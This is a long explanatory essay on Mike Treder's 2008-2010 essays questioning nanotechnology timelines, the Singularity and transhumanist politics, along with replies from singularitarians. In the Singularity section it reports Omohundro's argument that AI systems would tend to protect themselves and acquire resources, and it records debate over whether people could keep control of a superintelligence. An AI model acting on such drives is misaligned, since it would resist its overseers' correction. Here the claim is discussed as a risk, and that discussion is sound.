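# Mike Treder's Essays on the Singularity and Transhumanist Predictions, 2008 to 2010

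## Who was Mike Treder, and what had he warned of before he questioned the Singularity?

Mike Treder co-founded a research group on the risks of nanotechnology in 2002 and later managed a think tank close to the transhumanist movement. Between about 2008 and 2010 he wrote short essays questioning how futurists used the idea of the Singularity and what transhumanists expected of technology. The Singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by machines smarter than people, becomes so fast or so deep that no one can foresee what comes after it. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that earlier users of the term meant the arrival of machine superintelligence (an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field), while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in his 2005 book, meant a period of very rapid change in general. Transhumanism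 is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and fixed mental ability.

Treder studied biology at the University of Washington, managed radio stations and then worked for a large telecommunications firm in New Jersey, according to a biography in the November 2005 newsletter of Rocky Rawstern, editor of the website Nanotechnology Now. In December 2002 Treder and the inventor Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), which they ran as unpaid volunteers. Treder was its executive director for six years before he became managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), according to the institute's *Opening Remarks* (2010). The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes had founded IEET in 2004. The institute is technoprogressive, meaning that it supports emerging technologies,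 including human enhancement, but wants them regulated democratically and their benefits shared fairly.

Treder was involved in transhumanism before he held either job, and he was a member of the movement when he published his doubts about it. When he left the post after three years, Hughes (2011) recalled in *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012* that Treder had been among the first people to recruit him to transhumanism, in 2001, and that they had worked together on the board of the World Transhumanist Association. *The Transhumanist FAQ 3.0* also lists Treder among its contributors.

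### CRN's case for urgency

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) existed because of molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by machines that place molecules precisely and could make more such machines. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. CRN's *Nano Tomorrows Introduction* explains that molecular manufacturing is much narrower than "nanotechnology", which also covers lithography, materials science and parts of biotechnology.

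The reasoning starts with size. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, considered a scanning probe microscope, a laboratory instrument whose fine tip can move single atoms. It weighs about two kilograms. Laying down ten carbon atoms a second, it would need far longer than the age of the universe to produce its own weight. Now make the tool ten times smaller in every dimension. Its mass falls by a factor of a thousand, and because small parts have less far to travel it works about ten times faster, so it makes its own mass ten thousand times sooner. If L is the length of the tool and P its output relative to its own mass, then

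P ∝ 1/L⁴

A tool a million times smaller than the microscope, about 100 nanometres across, gains a factor of 10²⁴. Phoenix concluded that it could make its own mass in 100 seconds. (His inputs actually give 10 seconds. He slipped by a factor of ten early on, which does no harm to the argument.)

A machine this productive could also copy itself, provided it can build machines. Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* sketched a tabletop factory holding vast numbers of "fabricators", tiny devices that would join molecules under computer control. Phoenix calculated that it might build another factory, even one twice its size, in less than a day. At one doubling a day, a single factory would become more than a thousand in ten days and more than a million in twenty. The first fabricator would be the hard part to build, and Phoenix guessed in an interview with Rawstern (2003), *All About Bootstrapping*,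 that a crash programme could produce one in four or five years and a nanofactory some three months later.

Treder's own contribution was mostly about what people would do with such factories. In *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, he wrote that they "can't run amok, but the people using them might". The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology accordingly played down "grey goo", the scenario in which self-copying machines escape and consume their surroundings. In 2003 it said that grey goo should not be a primary concern, because greater dangers would come sooner.

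War came first among these. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) argued that a third world war had been prevented by mutually assured destruction, under which a nuclear attacker can expect to be destroyed too, and by trade, which gives countries a reason to stay on good terms. He thought molecular manufacturing would weaken both. A country that can make what it needs from local materials, with cheap energy, depends less on its trading partners. It can also design, test and stockpile weapons quickly, without the large research and industrial effort that lets others track a nuclear programme. Governments could then not be sure what a neighbour might have built by the following month, and would be tempted to strike first. Treder expected more countries to hold this power than hold nuclear weapons, and he feared that terrorist groups and factions within countries would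 get it too.

Treder warned that the same low costs also threatened jobs. He estimated that home-made electronics would probably cost about a dollar a pound, the price of the raw materials. He contrasted this with a steel industry worth over $700 billion, a semiconductor industry with billings of more than $150 billion a year, and the $600 billion a year that individual consumers spent on utilities and fuel. He added that China relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment, and that a collapse in demand for its exports could lead to violence.

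CRN's last point was about timing. Phoenix told Rawstern that governments cannot wait and react if only a few months separate the first laboratory success from millions of nanofactories. He wanted every nanofactory to have built-in restrictions so that it would build only approved designs, because one unrestricted machine that got past customs could supply a black market with copies.

The chain is coherent, but it assumes that manufacturing is the main obstacle to most projects. In *Revolution in a Box*, an interview with CRN for the website WorldChanging, Cascio (2006) objected that surveillance networks and space flight are hard for other reasons, such as design, power and scale. CRN replied that engineers spend much of their time compensating for slow and expensive prototypes, and that a team able to build a new one every few hours could skip a lot of that work. This answer is reasonable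 for an unmanned rocket but, as CRN granted, weaker for anything that people's lives depend on.

### The dates

Treder knew how much the timetable mattered. In *CRN at Five Years Old*, Treder (2008) wrote that unless CRN could establish urgency, its other positions might be "only of academic interest".

Phoenix made the earliest predictions. In August 2003 he had very little doubt that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take as few as ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). That November he told Rawstern that CRN expected someone to have built a nanofactory before 2015, with 2020 as the outer limit. In its early years, CRN's standard prediction was that the technology might become a reality by 2010, likely would by 2015, and almost certainly would by 2020. Treder (2007) still gave the last two dates in *Mild,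 Wild, and Magical* that April. Around the end of the year he was more guarded, and called a fifteen-year time frame "arguably optimistic" though "by no means outrageous" in a CRN announcement, ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution*.

By February 2008, CRN had pushed back its forecasts for molecular manufacturing by about five years. It now said the technology might arrive by 2010 to 2015, more plausibly would by 2015 to 2020, and almost certainly would by 2020 to 2025. Treder wrote that mainstream scientists had meanwhile moved their estimates from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so" and that the gap between them and CRN was closing, but he cited no survey to support this.

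### Between resignation and relinquishment

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had called for relinquishment, a worldwide halt to the most dangerous technologies, including nanotechnology. In his 2005 essay, Treder gave two reasons against a halt. Someone would develop molecular manufacturing anyway, because China, Europe and Japan all had nanotechnology programmes and the supporting tools kept improving. A halt would also mean giving up clean water, cheap energy and an end to most poverty. He thought waiting to see what happened was just as bad, because it led straight to the arms race.

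CRN told Cascio that it stood between resignation, which meant giving up on managing the technology, and relinquishment. It wanted development "as fast as it can be done safely and responsibly", because it thought the only realistic alternative was irresponsible development. It rejected the strict form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might carry a risk, because that form leaves out the risks of doing nothing. It accepted the active form, which asks people to choose the least risky workable plan. Cascio, who disclosed that he belonged to CRN's own task force, pressed the point that controls on nanofactories might stop only the law-abiding. CRN would not rule out regulation, and expected to need a mixture of top-down rules and bottom-up solutions.

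*Irresponsible Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2006), posted on 15 November 2006, gives the clearest account of what "responsible" meant in practice. It repeats a five-part definition that CRN had also given to Cascio. The definition requires people to take effective precautions against a new arms race, prevent any one nation, bloc or multinational company from monopolising the technology, and share its benefits widely enough to avoid a "nano-divide". It also requires them to recognise that the technology could help or harm the environment and adopt sensible global regulations on its use, and to guard against severe economic disruption, social chaos and the suffering that would follow. It does not name any institution that would achieve these goals.

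The philosopher Robert Sparrow thought something more basic was missing, the public's consent. Sparrow (2008), in *Talkin' 'Bout a (Nanotechnological) Revolution*, quoted CRN's claim that the next industrial revolution was "right around the corner" and asked how people would react if an unelected political group announced such a plan for their lives. He argued that if the claim is true, the revolution should wait until the public has voted on it. He also denied that technology is unstoppable, pointing out that humanity has largely turned away from chemical and biological weapons. This point applies directly to Treder's first reason against relinquishment, although a desktop factory that copies itself would be harder to police than a weapons plant.

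### Kurzweil in the same newsletter

Rawstern's November 2005 newsletter carried an interview with Treder and passages from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Treder mentions neither Kurzweil nor the Singularity in his answers, so the newsletter doesn't show what he thought of the Singularity at the time. Rawstern himself chose the passages, as a bonus for subscribers, and recommended the book.

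Asked to imagine 2020, Treder said that CRN's most pessimistic moments "read like bad science fiction" and its most optimistic ones sounded like a "hopelessly naive utopia". He attributed the bad outcomes to greed, fear and shortsightedness, and the good ones to people growing more generous as their own lives improve. He also wanted to explain molecular manufacturing to the public "without nanobots".

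Treder was by then working with Kurzweil. Three months earlier he had announced a CRN task force on the effects of nanotechnology, with Kurzweil and Bostrom among its first members (IEET, *Treder Forms Task Force to Study Societal Implications of Nanotech*, 2005). *Small Machines, Big Choices*, a short abstract by Treder and Phoenix on the risks of molecular manufacturing, comes closer to the subject of the Singularity. It lists "radically enhanced intelligences" among the dangers, along with war and oppressive government.

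### The dispute over feasibility

In his 2008 review, Treder wrote that CRN and its allies "apparently have won the argument" about whether molecular manufacturing was possible. The physicist Richard Jones disagreed. He mainly criticized the idea of the nanobot, a robot smaller than a cell that would travel through the body making repairs, on which Kurzweil had based many of his hopes. In *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, a February 2009 post on the blog Soft Machines, Jones argued that nanobot designers had relied on habits from mechanical engineering that do not work at such a small scale. In warm water at that scale, molecules constantly hit every object, the water is effectively as thick as treacle, and surfaces stick together. Living cells make use of these conditions, which would hinder gears and bearings made of diamond-like material.

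Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the best-known designers of such machines, had answered an earlier article of his by saying that these were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones took their points one by one:

- They said that sealed housings would keep the gears clean. He replied that a medical robot must let some molecules in and out, and that he had seen no convincing design for a port that admits those and nothing else.
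- They said that most tiny diamond crystals stay stable if their surfaces have the right treatment. He cited simulations in which particles just over a nanometre wide rearranged their surfaces by themselves.
- They said that rigid surfaces can slide over each other with almost no friction. He answered that diamond parts this small would be "rather floppy" at room temperature, so that energy might leak away as heat.
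- They said that diamond nanomachines had received "zero years" of intense research. He pointed out that both men had held research jobs in the field.

Jones conceded that these objections did not prove nanobots physically impossible. Some of them don't apply to CRN's nanofactory, which would work in a vacuum, away from blood and proteins. The doubts about diamond surfaces, friction and heat do apply, and Phoenix himself wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet studied how to make nanoscale parts reliable despite thermal noise and surface forces.

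In a 2008 essay for *Nature Nanotechnology*, which he also posted on Soft Machines, Jones made a separate complaint that CRN was in reality an advocacy organisation for Drexler's vision. Drawing on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, he argued that earnest discussion of a technology's dangers makes the technology seem more credible, and so draws attention away from whether it is plausible.

### Molecular manufacturing in 2025 and 2026

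The question was still open when Coefficient Giving's *Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a funder's review that first appeared in 2015 and uses a newer name for roughly the same idea, found no consensus on feasibility. Experiments have since progressed, with Freitas and Merkle taking part. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), all at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, reversed the usual microscope arrangement. Specially made molecules on the sample surface act as tools, and the instrument brings the piece under construction to them. Jobes, Ma and colleagues (May 2026) used the method to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon and to build short carbon chains step by step. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), researchers at the company also added carbon atoms to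 a silicon surface and removed silicon atoms from it.

These experiments demonstrate building by mechanical placement, as Drexler proposed. They took place at 4 kelvin, about −269°C, and Future Timeline (2026) describes applications as a distant goal. Phoenix's 2005 paper had described three stages of development: precise assembly under digital control, then tools that build more tools, then the joining of their output into large products. The Canadian work belongs to the first stage, but CRN's fears all depended on the second, because a single microscope placing atoms one or two at a time does not threaten an industry such as steel. Phoenix's loosest estimate, made in August 2003, allowed three decades and so runs until 2033. But every date in CRN's standard formula, including the revised "almost certainly" of 2020 to 2025, has passed without a nanofactory, and Ventura (2026), in *Engines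 of Creation at 40*, still calls it a long-term goal.

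## What did Treder say about the Singularity, and how did believers answer?

Treder's work on molecular manufacturing suggested to him a practical route to the Singularity. In August 2008, while still at CRN, he posted a comment on an interview with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who had popularized the term. Treder wrote in *Vinge's Singularity* (2008) that a nanofactory might fit the power of a present-day supercomputer into a device the size of a grain of sand. Thousands or millions of these devices linked together would supply all the hardware needed to reach superintelligence by brute force. But he questioned whether hardware was enough, since nobody yet knew what software it would take or how intelligence and consciousness emerge from the human body, including the glands and sensory organs as well as the brain.

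Vinge had predicted in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Treder wondered whether that meant the end of humans, and whether anyone could influence the outcome. He pointed readers to the blogger Michael Anissimov, but said he was "less confident" than Anissimov that people could guide what a superintelligence would want. He also conceded that the subject might be "much ado about nothing", with society adapting gradually as it always had. Since nobody could know, he recommended working through several possible futures and preparing for the worse ones.

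### "Singing the Singularity"

Treder published his main essay on the subject, *Singing the Singularity*, on 16 July 2009, after his move to IEET. The coming Singularity Summit, a conference in New York that October, prompted the essay. The speakers included Kurzweil, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and two of IEET's own fellows, so Treder was partly writing about colleagues. Treder (2009) complained that a useful concept had become "over-invested with emotion, ideological leanings, and tangential agendas", and asked whether its value could be recovered.

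Treder quoted three definitions of the Singularity without choosing between them. The Summit's organisers meant a point after the creation of strong AI, or the enhancement of human intelligence, beyond which present models of the future may no longer be reliable. IEET's encyclopedia described events accelerating until "normal unenhanced humans" could neither predict nor understand them. Kurzweil defined it broadly and added that the change would be irreversible. Treder wrote that people usually expect an intelligence explosion to cause it, a runaway process in which a machine improves its own intelligence and so becomes better at improving it further.

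His survey of opinion was just as short and did not compare rival theories of how the Singularity might happen. He adopted the organisers' division between people who welcome the Singularity and try to hasten it, and people who think it dangerous, undesirable or unlikely. He was most interested in the singularitarians, who expect a Singularity and think others should help bring it about safely. Treder used a looser definition, taken from a prominent singularitarian, under which they need only think that a Singularity could happen and would be welcome. His critics later found this definition the easiest point to attack.

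Treder first argued that anyone who calls an event as debatable as the Singularity inevitable loses credibility on everything else. He admitted that "transhumanists like myself" run a similar risk whenever they speculate. He was more troubled by the claim that the Singularity would be good, because the people who said so also admitted that they did not know what it would be like.

The agenda Treder attacked most directly was technocracy, or government by experts. Some singularitarians, he wrote, claimed that only they could make the Singularity "friendly", meaning that the resulting superintelligence would be safe and helpful to people. He called this claim "childishly naive" and took it to imply that elected politicians and regulators would only get in the way. He also saw a parallel with Christian millenarians, who expect a coming event to put the world right. If a superintelligence will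 soon solve poverty, war and climate change, there seems little reason to work on them now.

Treder's last objection was to the idea that people could control a Singularity. He argued that nearly every important technology has been used for both good and harm, and that people have not learned to restrain themselves well enough to prevent the harm. He saw no reason to expect that to change soon, and called the plan to make a Singularity friendly "hopelessly hubristic".

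Treder still thought it reasonable to expect "some sort of intelligence-driven discontinuity", probably before 2100. He thought people should learn as much as they could about it and look for ways to influence events "toward a mostly positive outcome". He considered the Singularity worth discussing as long as futurists stayed sceptical and humble, and treated the relief of suffering today as no less important than the promises of future technology.

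The popular idea of the Singularity combines a forecast of when it will come, a theory of how machines would bring it about, and a judgement that it would be good. Treder disputed the certainty of the forecast and thought the judgement was rash. He did not dispute the theory, though in 2008 he had asked what the Singularity would need besides fast computers.

### The timetable

Kurzweil's dates are the best known. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Treder mentioned neither year in his July essay. He came closest that September, when he discussed an IEET poll asking readers whether a Singularity was "certain to occur before the middle of this century".

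Treder (2009) reported in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* that only 6 per cent agreed, and he took this as a healthy sign. A reader, Andrew Sisk, pointed out that he had misread the figures. The polling software divided the number of readers who agreed with each statement by the total number of agreements across all statements, not by the number of readers. (If a poll had ten statements and every reader agreed with all of them, each would score 10 per cent.) Treder added a correction at the top of the essay, beginning "Boy, do I have egg on my face". The poll would have been weak evidence in any case, since IEET had deliberately worded many of the statements to sound certain.

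He wrote that IEET's job was to promote principles that could guide technology towards good results, and that nobody could do that well while refusing to consider any outcome but the one they expected. This argument did not depend on the poll, and by October 2010 he was applying it to futurists in general. In the abstract for a conference talk, *TransVision 2010 Presentation by Mike Treder* (2010), he wrote that many optimistic forecasts from the 1970s to the 1990s had failed while unexpected events had mattered a great deal, and he suggested preparing for surprises instead of predicting.

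How well Kurzweil's record supports this depends on who scores it. In 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 per cent. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, a long comparison of forecasters, put it at 7 per cent. A gap that wide must come largely from how each scored vague or half-fulfilled predictions, and Luu accuses Kurzweil of "rounding up" facts in his own favour. Luu also criticizes Kurzweil for assuming that exponential progress must continue because it has continued so far, and this criticism is closer to Treder's complaint than either accuracy score is.

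Vinge was more careful than Treder had made him sound. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a July 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to those dates but called the Singularity only the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. His window has four years left and Kurzweil's first date is three years away, so neither forecast has failed. Treder's estimate, some time before 2100, is so loose that it cannot be proved wrong for decades.

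### Would a self-improving machine run away?

Popular accounts of the Singularity often merge two separate ideas, faster computers and self-improving machines. Yudkowsky writes that the Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. He starts from the "intelligence explosion", a term the statistician I. J. Good coined for the feedback that would begin once an AI was smart enough to rewrite itself.

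Whether that feedback runs away depends on how much each round of improvement adds. Here is an invented example, which comes neither from Treder nor from his critics. A machine starts with an ability of 100 on some scale, and its first redesign of itself adds 20. Suppose that each later redesign adds half as much as the one before: 10, then 5, then 2.5. After n rounds its ability is

100 + 40 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

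This creeps towards 140 and never reaches it. Now suppose that each redesign adds 20 per cent to whatever ability the machine already has. After n rounds the figure is

100 × 1.2ⁿ

That comes to about 619 after ten rounds and more than 3,800 after twenty. Both machines improve themselves and gain the same amount in the first round, so nobody could tell from an early success which kind of machine it was.

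If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds will fit into two years, and the second formula then gives an infinite ability. This is a "singularity" in the mathematical sense, a point where a function breaks down because its value grows towards infinity. A real machine would reach some limit before that happened.

Believers and sympathizers disagreed about which pattern of progress to expect. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, a possibility they nicknamed "foom". An engineer who commented on Treder's essay expected progress at a rate between linear and exponential, with false starts and roadblocks. Another commenter doubted that intelligence alone could drive self-improvement and suggested that reflection and consciousness might matter too.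 Treder had asked a similar question in 2008.

The philosopher David Thorstad went much further than Treder in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). He argued that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas become harder to find as research advances and a single slow step can hold up all the others. Those are reasons to expect something like the first formula. In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and a co-author answered recent critics of this kind with both philosophical arguments and evidence, and concluded that people should take the hypothesis more seriously than many do. They defend a fairly modest version, in which technology advances rapidly once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Thorstad's target was the stronger claim that self-improving machines would quickly become many times more intelligent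 than people, so both sides could be right. Treder's "some sort of intelligence-driven discontinuity" is vague enough to fit the modest version.

### How believers answered

Hughes, IEET's executive director, was pleased with the reaction. In IEET's July newsletter, *Emergence* (2009), he wrote that Treder's summary had "irked a few of the S^ faithful" ("S^" meant the Singularity) and that blog subscriptions were climbing daily.

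The angriest reply in the comments accused Treder of either not knowing what singularitarians thought or misrepresenting them for political ends. The commenter used "singularitarians" to mean admirers of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on making superintelligent AI safe. He said none of them assumed the Singularity would necessarily be good, and that the definition Treder had used came from a declaration Yudkowsky had written ten years earlier, as a teenager, and had since disowned. He also said Treder was blaming them for two incompatible mistakes: assuming the outcome would be good, and believing it could be good if someone managed it carefully.

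This last point is fair, since people who work on making a superintelligence safe evidently think it might be unsafe. Treder had written of "some (all?) singularitarians", and the question mark let him accuse everyone without having to support the charge. A milder commenter also saw little dogmatism in current writing, where most people said only that a Singularity *may* happen and *may* be good.

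Hughes defended Treder by estimating that about ten thousand times more people had met the Singularity through Kurzweil than through the Singularity Institute's forums. He said most of these fans simply wanted to "bring it on", regardless of Yudkowsky's change of mind. The ratio was rhetorical and Hughes offered no survey, but Kurzweil's readers surely outnumbered the institute's. Still, the defence doesn't cover the whole essay. Treder also mocked people who claimed to hold the keys to a "friendly" Singularity, and "friendly" was the institute's own term, so he could hardly have meant only Kurzweil's readers.

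Hughes added his own objections. Ben Goertzel, a speaker at the Summit, had suggested that AI might emerge from the internet without being designed, in which case a carefully built friendly AI could at best arrive first. Hughes also mocked the assumption that every artificial mind would want "global mastery", an impulse he attributed to the average 20-year-old male singularitarian. He thought the movement should talk to cybersecurity specialists.

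Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, wrote a longer answer on his own blog, which one commenter recommended as "thorough". Another commenter, Giulio, who was in IEET himself, agreed with most of it but found it too defensive. Anissimov asked how anyone could avoid being defensive after being called childishly naive. He also denied in the thread that the institute's supporters opposed regulation, and mentioned that Carl Shulman, an intern there, had recently given a conference talk on arms control and intelligence explosions. He told Hughes that the case for runaway AI rested on technical arguments, such as Steve Omohundro's paper "Basic AI Drives", and that critics should address those arguments instead of looking for political motives behind them.

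That was a good answer to Hughes, but it did not resolve Treder's doubt about control. Omohundro had argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, which is a reason to expect trouble. Nobody in the thread explained how people would keep a superintelligence friendly. Treder never explained how trying to make the Singularity friendly differed from his own wish to influence events towards a mostly positive outcome. The two sides were closer on control than their tone suggests. Treder wrote that he differed from singularitarians in doubting "our chances of keeping complete control", but his angriest critic had claimed only that careful management could help.

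The commenter Khannea Suntzu first warned that a Singularity would magnify whatever values the world had when it began, including its greed and its indifference to the poor. Later she wrote that she would accept even one that was 75 per cent likely to kill everyone, because life was already unbearable for so many. Treder had attributed the "bring it on" attitude to optimism, but hers came from despair. She thought the only protection was to make sure that desperate people had something to lose.

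Another reader asked whether it was self-defeating to apply common sense to an event that would transform the basis of common sense. If so, the same objection would apply equally to any confidence that the event would be good.

### Who would decide

Much of the thread was about who had been invited to speak at the Summit. The biologist Athena Andreadis, an IEET fellow, and others complained that nearly all the speakers were men. Anissimov replied that the institute was looking for a female speaker but that few women worked on general AI or decision theory, and that two of its six paid staff were women. Andreadis answered that all seven of the institute's directors and seven of its eight advisers were men. She found IEET little better, with five male directors and four women among its sixteen ordinary fellows. Another commenter noted that several of the invited men, including Hanson, did not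 work on general AI or decision theory.

Treder took part in the quarrel, which bears on his worry about a few clever people deciding for everyone. He wrote in the thread that technology was "only one factor among many that will determine our fate", and Giulio agreed completely. In September Treder returned to the theme by endorsing a talk that Cascio was to give in New York on the day the Summit opened. Cascio complained that leading Singularity proponents described the future without politics or culture. Treder added that arguments in boardrooms and government shape new technologies, and that people who care about the results should join those arguments now.

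Singularitarians kept objecting that critics had misunderstood them. That September the sceptical blog Weird Things (2009) published a rebuttal from Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, who disliked its coverage of Kurzweil's businesses. A year later, however, Anissimov, by then the institute's media director, himself attacked transhumanists who sat waiting for technology to solve every problem. The same blog reported this with some satisfaction in *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010). Since Anissimov was making the same charge that Treder had made in July 2009, the people Treder described did exist, even if he was wrong to suggest that they might include all singularitarians.

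Kurzweil still draws this criticism. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, reviewed his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer* and found it too idealistic about problems that technology cannot solve alone. Treder had also expected those who hoped to build a superintelligence to regard regulators as a nuisance, but some of the people closest to the technology have since called for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, a leading AI company, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models.

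## What did he doubt in transhumanist hopes, and how did readers respond?

Eight months before Treder published his essay on the Singularity, a plan to control the world's climate alarmed him. On 14 November 2008, CRN, IEET and the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, held a seminar on catastrophic risks in Mountain View, California. J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, spoke about a "Weather Machine". In his post "Weather Balloons Gone Wild", which IEET dated 16 November, Treder called Hall's talk "perhaps the most disturbing presentation" of the seminar.

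### The Weather Machine

Hall described the design in the Foresight Institute's *The weather machine*, an edited version of a talk he called futurism and not engineering. Each unit is a hydrogen balloon between a millimetre and a centimetre across, with a diamond shell perhaps one nanometre thick and a flat mirror across its middle. It floats about twenty miles up, above the weather, and carries a radio receiver, a computer, a GPS receiver and just enough power to tilt itself. About five quintillion (5 × 10¹⁸) of the centimetre-wide balloons would cover the globe.

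Nanotechnology comes in because of the weight. The Earth's surface is about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and diamond weighs about 3.5 tonnes per cubic metre. If the balloons, squashed flat, made a sheet six nanometres thick, the total would be

5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² × 6 × 10⁻⁹ m × 3.5 t/m³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ tonnes

Hall's own figure was ten million tonnes, about as much material as in a hundred miles of freeway. A sheet as thick as a party balloon would need roughly 100 billion tonnes.

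The mirrors could face the sun to reflect its light back into space, or turn edge-on to let it through. At night they could trap heat rising from the ground. Hall put the warming effect of carbon dioxide at about one watt per square metre and the sunlight under the machine's control at about a thousand. (The first figure is a global average, but the second is for full sun. Averaged over the globe, day and night, sunlight comes to about 340 watts, still far more than he needed.) Controlling the climate alone would take only a few tenths of a per cent of a full machine. He thought a full one might double the world's output by making land in northern Canada and Russia as valuable as land in California.

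The balloons could also focus a thousand square kilometres of sunlight onto one square kilometre of solar panels, producing as much power as a thousand nuclear reactors. The same beam would be a weapon if aimed at a fleet or a city. Hall compared it to a one-kiloton bomb going off every second, although a trillion watts comes to one kiloton about every four seconds. He expected military advantage to be the most pressing reason for building the machine, since its owner could punish a rival with twenty years without a summer. Hall called it "troubling" that a small country with only 5 per cent of a machine could set its balloons to freeze the planet if an enemy destroyed the controls. He expected several rival clouds of balloons later in the century, and hoped their owners would negotiate.

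Others in the audience were uneasy too. Peter (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks conference*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, called the talk "by far the most provocative" and hoped the machine could not be as powerful as Hall claimed. He doubted the doomsday switch because an attacker might also be able to destroy the balloons. Another participant, Chris Hibbert, asked how the owners would keep hackers out, and Hall's answer did not reassure Peter.

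Treder returned to the subject on 21 November in "The Magnitude of Risk". The IEET newsletter's summary of the post gives only the claim he was discussing, that molecular manufacturing would end worries about climate change because something as simple as tiny balloons with adjustable mirrors could provide all the control people need. His objections are clearer in what he wrote before and after.

He thought engineering on this scale was itself dangerous. Phoenix and Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, had already listed environmentally destructive planet-scale engineering among the main risks of molecular manufacturing, along with advanced weapons. In May 2009 he expected someone to attempt geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) within a decade or two. In a post summarized by IEET, he wrote that advanced nanotechnology could then enable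 far larger projects "for better or for worse". Two weeks later, according to IEET, he warned that the results could be catastrophic whether or not people tried to solve global warming.

Treder also objected to delaying action on global warming. In July 2009 he noted that some of his colleagues expected new technologies to deal with the problem so effectively that drastic measures were unnecessary for now. In *Drawing Lines*, Treder (2009) wrote "I disagree", though he accepted the question as legitimate.

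Treder had spent six years telling people that molecular manufacturing might be close, so he could hardly dismiss the balloons as fantasy. But his case against waiting holds even if Hall was right about the technology. The machine might come decades late, or its first owner might use it to threaten everyone else, and carbon dioxide would keep accumulating in the meantime.

Hall shared much of the worry. After Treder wrote another post mocking "techno-rapturists" and their "glib answers about miraculous nanotechnology solutions", Hall replied in the Foresight Institute's *Martian Graffiti*. He said that Foresight's view was much closer to CRN's than Treder implied, and that a Weather Machine worried him far more than natural climate change. He feared that people might be so anxious about the climate that they would switch the machine on while understanding the atmosphere no better than the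 Federal Reserve had understood the economy in 1929. Several governments might also build machines and fight with them, and then nuclear weapons would be "trivial by comparison". Hall still thought that someone would build one this century. The label "techno-rapturist" fits him poorly, since neither of his pieces argued for putting off other measures against warming.

### How fast, and for whom?

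By the following summer, Treder was writing about what transhumanists wanted as well as what they expected. In *Technoprogressives and Transhumanists*, posted on 25 June, Treder (2009) asked how quickly people should develop technologies that could transform human beings, and how many people should be able to benefit from them. He used the answers to separate three groups. The third, bioconservatives, oppose using technology to remake human beings.

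| Group | How quickly? | Who should benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-line bioconservatives | Not at all | No one |
| Technoprogressives | Most say "cautiously, but aggressively"; some may say slowly | Everyone, or as many as feasible |
| Transhumanists | Nearly all say "cautiously, but aggressively" or full speed ahead | Anything from everyone to only the elite |

Treder considered himself both a technoprogressive and a transhumanist, and thought his views fairly radical for either group. He wanted the benefits of technology to be available to everyone who wanted them, and he repeated CRN's old formula that development should go as fast as is safe and responsible. He found it hardest to understand transhumanists who wanted rapid development with little concern for the consequences and would leave the benefits to those who could pay, however high the price. He associated part of this outlook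 with the novelist Ayn Rand, whose books celebrate self-interest and unregulated capitalism.

Two people could agree on every date in Kurzweil's books and still land at opposite corners of Treder's chart, because neither of its questions is about whether the technologies will work or when they will arrive. So Treder disagreed with the libertarian wing of transhumanism about fairness and caution, whereas his complaint about the Singularity had been partly about overconfident forecasting. The climate argument involved both, because people who meant to wait for a technical solution were basing a political choice on a forecast.

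That March, Treder (2009) had reminded readers in *What is a Technoprogressive?* that technoprogressives want democratic regulation. A transhumanist who rejected democracy would be rejecting Treder's condition for supporting the technology.

### Peter Thiel and democracy

The investor Peter Thiel wrote in an essay for Cato Unbound, a website of the libertarian Cato Institute, that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". Gizmodo quoted the essay's central passages. Thiel argued that since 1920, the growth in the number of people on welfare and the extension of the vote to women had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms, because libertarians find it hard to win over either group. He concluded that libertarians should look for an escape from politics altogether.

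Thiel's money made his views matter to transhumanists. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Libertarians Diss Democracy* identified him as a donor to the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to found city-states on ocean platforms, and to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on ageing. Patri Friedman, who ran the Seasteading Institute, argued that platforms were cheap compared with winning a war, an election or a revolution. The commentator Michael Lind thought seasteaders sounded a lot like Peter Pan.

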